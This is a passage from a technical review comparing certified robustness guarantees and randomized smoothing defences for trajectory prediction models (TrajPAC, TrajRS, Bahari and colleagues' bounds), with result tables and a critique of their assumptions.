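Smoothing increased final displacement error (FDE) by 1 to 9 centimetres. EqMotion was the most accurate predictor, but D-Pool had the lowest certified FDE, and Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the most robust. However, D-Pool's margin was only 7 centimetres, and smoothing reduced its accuracy the most.

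The social force model had the largest bounds, which Bahari and colleagues attributed to its sensitivity to the input. Its forecasts were therefore not necessarily stable, even though the collision attacks almost never succeeded against it.

The certified collision rates are harder to interpret, because a neighbour inside the box means only that the guarantee cannot rule out a collision. The forecast may be unable to reach that part of the box, and in a dense crowd, a box that extends a metre from the forecast will often contain somebody. Bahari and colleagues present the gap between 10.6% and 57% as a sign of sensitivity to noise, but an attacker might achieve a collision rate far below 57%.

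The box grows when the attacker may alter everyone's path. For EqMotion, its half-diagonal at the last step rose from 0.99 to 1.21 metres while the FDE stayed at 1.13. When EqMotion made 20 forecasts instead of one, its certified FDE fell from 2.07 to 1.38 metres, but the lower figure counts only the forecast with the lowest certified FDE, so it has the same weakness as best-of-20 scores.

The attack on EqMotion does not show whether smoothing made the model more robust. On the same scenes, the original model's worst FDE was at least 1.73 metres and the smoothed model's was at most 1.87 metres, so either model could have the lower worst FDE. The smoothed model's advantage is that its worst FDE has a known upper limit.

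Even that limit is an estimate, because the theorem uses exact percentiles, while Bahari and colleagues' algorithm estimates them from 100 forecasts without allowing for sampling error. The 69th of 100 sorted values could lie anywhere from about the 60th to the 77th percentile of the true distribution. Using more samples would reduce this uncertainty and should still be fast enough, since smoothing with 100 copies on a single graphics card increased EqMotion's forecasting time only from 0.07 to 0.10 seconds.

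### TrajRS: a certified radius

The same property of noise also works in reverse, starting from a required result and finding the largest perturbation it can survive. Some of the researchers behind TrajPAC took this approach in TrajRS. Zhang and colleagues call a noisy copy safe if the predictor's closest forecast is within s of the true path. In a stricter version, all its possible forecasts have to be. If p is the probability that a noisy copy is safe, the certified radius is:

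R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For any perturbation of size up to R, at least half of the noisy copies remain safe. If σ is 0.4 metres and 90% of the copies are safe, R is 0.4 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.4 × 1.28, or 0.51 metres. Like Bahari and colleagues' limit, this is a total over the whole input. If an attacker alters one person's eight positions equally, the guarantee covers a shift of up to 0.51/√8, or 0.18 metres, in each position.

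In practice, nobody knows p exactly, so Zhang and colleagues run many noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit. These are the certified radii in metres for one person at HOTEL under the stricter version, where a dash means that TrajRS could not certify any radius:

| Predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
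| AgentFormer | – | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | – | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The repeated 0.73 is the highest value the test can produce with these settings. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies, a σ of 0.3 and a significance level of 0.001. Even if all 1,000 copies are safe, the lower confidence limit on p is below 1. Splitting the 0.001 equally between the upper and lower ends gives:

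p = 0.0005^(1/1000) = 0.9924

R = 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.9924) = 0.3 × 2.43 = 0.73

The calculation gives a ceiling of 0.73 metres, or 0.74 with the one-sided limit that the paper describes. For one person in the Stanford Drone Dataset, with σ at 3 pixels, the same calculation gives 7.29 pixels, which the paper reports for MID at its two largest thresholds. The table therefore cannot show whether Trajectron++ or MID is more robust, or how far beyond 0.73 metres either would remain safe. Ten times as many copies would raise the ceiling only to 0.95 metres.

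### What a TrajRS certificate leaves open

TrajRS needs the true future path to decide whether a copy is safe, so researchers can use it to certify a predictor on recordings, but a car cannot use it to check a forecast it has just made. Computing Bahari and colleagues' box does not require the true future path, although computing their certified final displacement error (FDE) does.

The 2-metre threshold in the main ETH/UCY experiments is also generous. If a forecast drifts steadily to one side and has an ADE of 2 metres, its final position is off by 3.7 metres, the width of a traffic lane. At the 4-metre and 5-metre thresholds in the table, a forecast that a pedestrian will stop immediately would count as safe even if she keeps walking at normal speed, because its ADE is about 3.5 metres.

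The paper's definition also lets an attacker alter each person's path by up to r, while its theorem limits the Euclidean norm of everyone's changes combined. If three people's paths each change by r, that norm is r√3, so a certified radius of 0.51 metres satisfies the definition only for r up to 0.30 metres. With 26 people, even the ceiling of 0.73 metres allows only 0.14 metres each.

The theorem covers a majority of the noisy copies, but TrajRS produces its output path by clustering the forecasts for all of them. Zhang and colleagues check that this path is within s of the truth for the unaltered input, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will still be within s after an attack.

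The effect on accuracy varied widely. These are the best-of-20 ADEs in metres on 500 samples from ETH/UCY:

| Predictor | Original | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| MID | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| MemoNet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothing doesn't severely reduce accuracy. MemoNet is an exception, since its error nearly tripled at the highest noise level.

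The improvements for Trajectron++ and MID are suspicious for another reason. With noise of 1 metre on every coordinate, the path of someone who moves half a metre between observations is barely recognisable, yet both predictors scored better than with clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to clustering, which groups 200,000 forecasts into 20 and scores only the one closest to the true path. Noise scatters the forecasts in many directions, so one of the 20 is likely to be near the true path, much as with the fan of straight lines that beat Social GAN. This also makes the closest forecast easier to certify, but it does not make the forecasts more useful to a planner.

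The strongest evidence for TrajRS comes from comparing smoothed predictors with the original ones under PGD attacks. On ETH/UCY, the share of samples certified as safe after smoothing was higher than the share on which the original predictors withstood PGD attacks, until the radius approached the ceiling. A stronger attack could only lower the original predictors' share, so the comparison favours smoothing, at least by the closest-forecast measure.

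The stricter version requires at least 99% of a copy's forecasts to be safe, rather than all of them. It takes 1,000 forecasts for each of 1,000 copies, or a million per scene. The table covers one person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that certifying all forecasts works best with large thresholds.

### Smoothing without a guarantee

Smoothing can also serve as a defence without a certificate. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tests this on two vehicle predictors by averaging each one's forecasts over 20 noisy copies of the input, with the noise added either to the car's positions or to its acceleration and steering.

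No single kind of noise suited both predictors. Trajectron++ did better with noise on positions and ADAPT with noise on the controls. These are the ADEs in metres for those combinations at the lowest noise level, without retraining. The datasets are L-GAP, from a driving simulator, and rounD, from German roundabouts:

| Predictor and dataset | No attack, original | No attack, smoothed | 1-metre attack, original | 1-metre attack, smoothed |
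|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in all four cases, but by only 2% for Trajectron++ on L-GAP. On rounD, it more than halved Trajectron++'s error under attack but almost tripled its error without one. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy on normal data as marginal at most, which doesn't fit the rounD result for Trajectron++.

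Training Trajectron++ with noise on the controls gave much better protection on rounD. Its error under the 1-metre attack fell to 1.10 metres, but its error without an attack rose from the original predictor's 0.12 metres to 0.38. Poorly chosen noise could increase the error under attack. With the highest level of control noise and no retraining, a 0.25-metre attack raised the error to 10.6 metres, compared with 5.0 for the unsmoothed predictor.

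It is unclear whether the attacker optimised against the smoothed predictors or the original ones. If it was the original ones, these results could overstate the protection from smoothing, as earlier results did when Saadatnejad and colleagues first tested smoothed paths on D-Pool.

### Comparing the guarantees

The three certification methods make different statements about different models:

| | TrajPAC | Bahari and colleagues | TrajRS |
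|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | The original predictor | The median over noisy copies | A majority vote over noisy copies |
| Permitted change | 3 cm per coordinate, for everyone | 10 cm in total, for the target | The certified radius in total, for everyone |
| What the method guarantees | Closest forecast within s, for at least 99% of random perturbations | Forecast inside a box, for every perturbation | At least half of the copies safe, for every perturbation |
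| Accuracy without an attack | Unchanged | FDE 1% to 8% higher | ADE from half to nearly three times the original |
| Time | Minutes to hours per person | 0.1 seconds per forecast | 10,000 noisy copies per scene, or a million forecasts for the stricter version |

Of these methods, only TrajPAC tests the predictor a developer already has, but an attacker could still exploit the remaining 1%. TrajRS can certify the largest changes, partly because its accuracy requirement is so loose. Bahari and colleagues' method is the most practical for a car or robot, since it produces bounds during use and a planner could avoid the whole box. However, a box that extends a metre from the forecast in each direction might make the planner very cautious in a crowd.

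Their 10-centimetre limit is also too small to cover a typical collision attack. S-ATTack moved D-Pool's observed positions by 4.2 centimetres on average. Over nine positions, that gives a Euclidean norm of at least 12.6 centimetres, even if the attacker spreads the change evenly. None of these guarantees covers a tracker that loses a neighbour or swaps two people's identities, which can move an observed position by more than a metre.

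These guarantees also don't directly limit how close two forecast paths can come, which is what S-ATTack exploits. Bahari and colleagues' boxes could provide such a limit if they account for an attacker who may alter everyone's path. If two people's boxes stay more than 20 centimetres apart at every step, no permitted perturbation can make their forecasts collide. But the boxes' half-diagonal averages 1.21 metres at the last step, so the boxes of two people who pass 1.2 metres apart near the end of the forecast would probably overlap. Until the bounds are much tighter, this guarantee would cover few close encounters.
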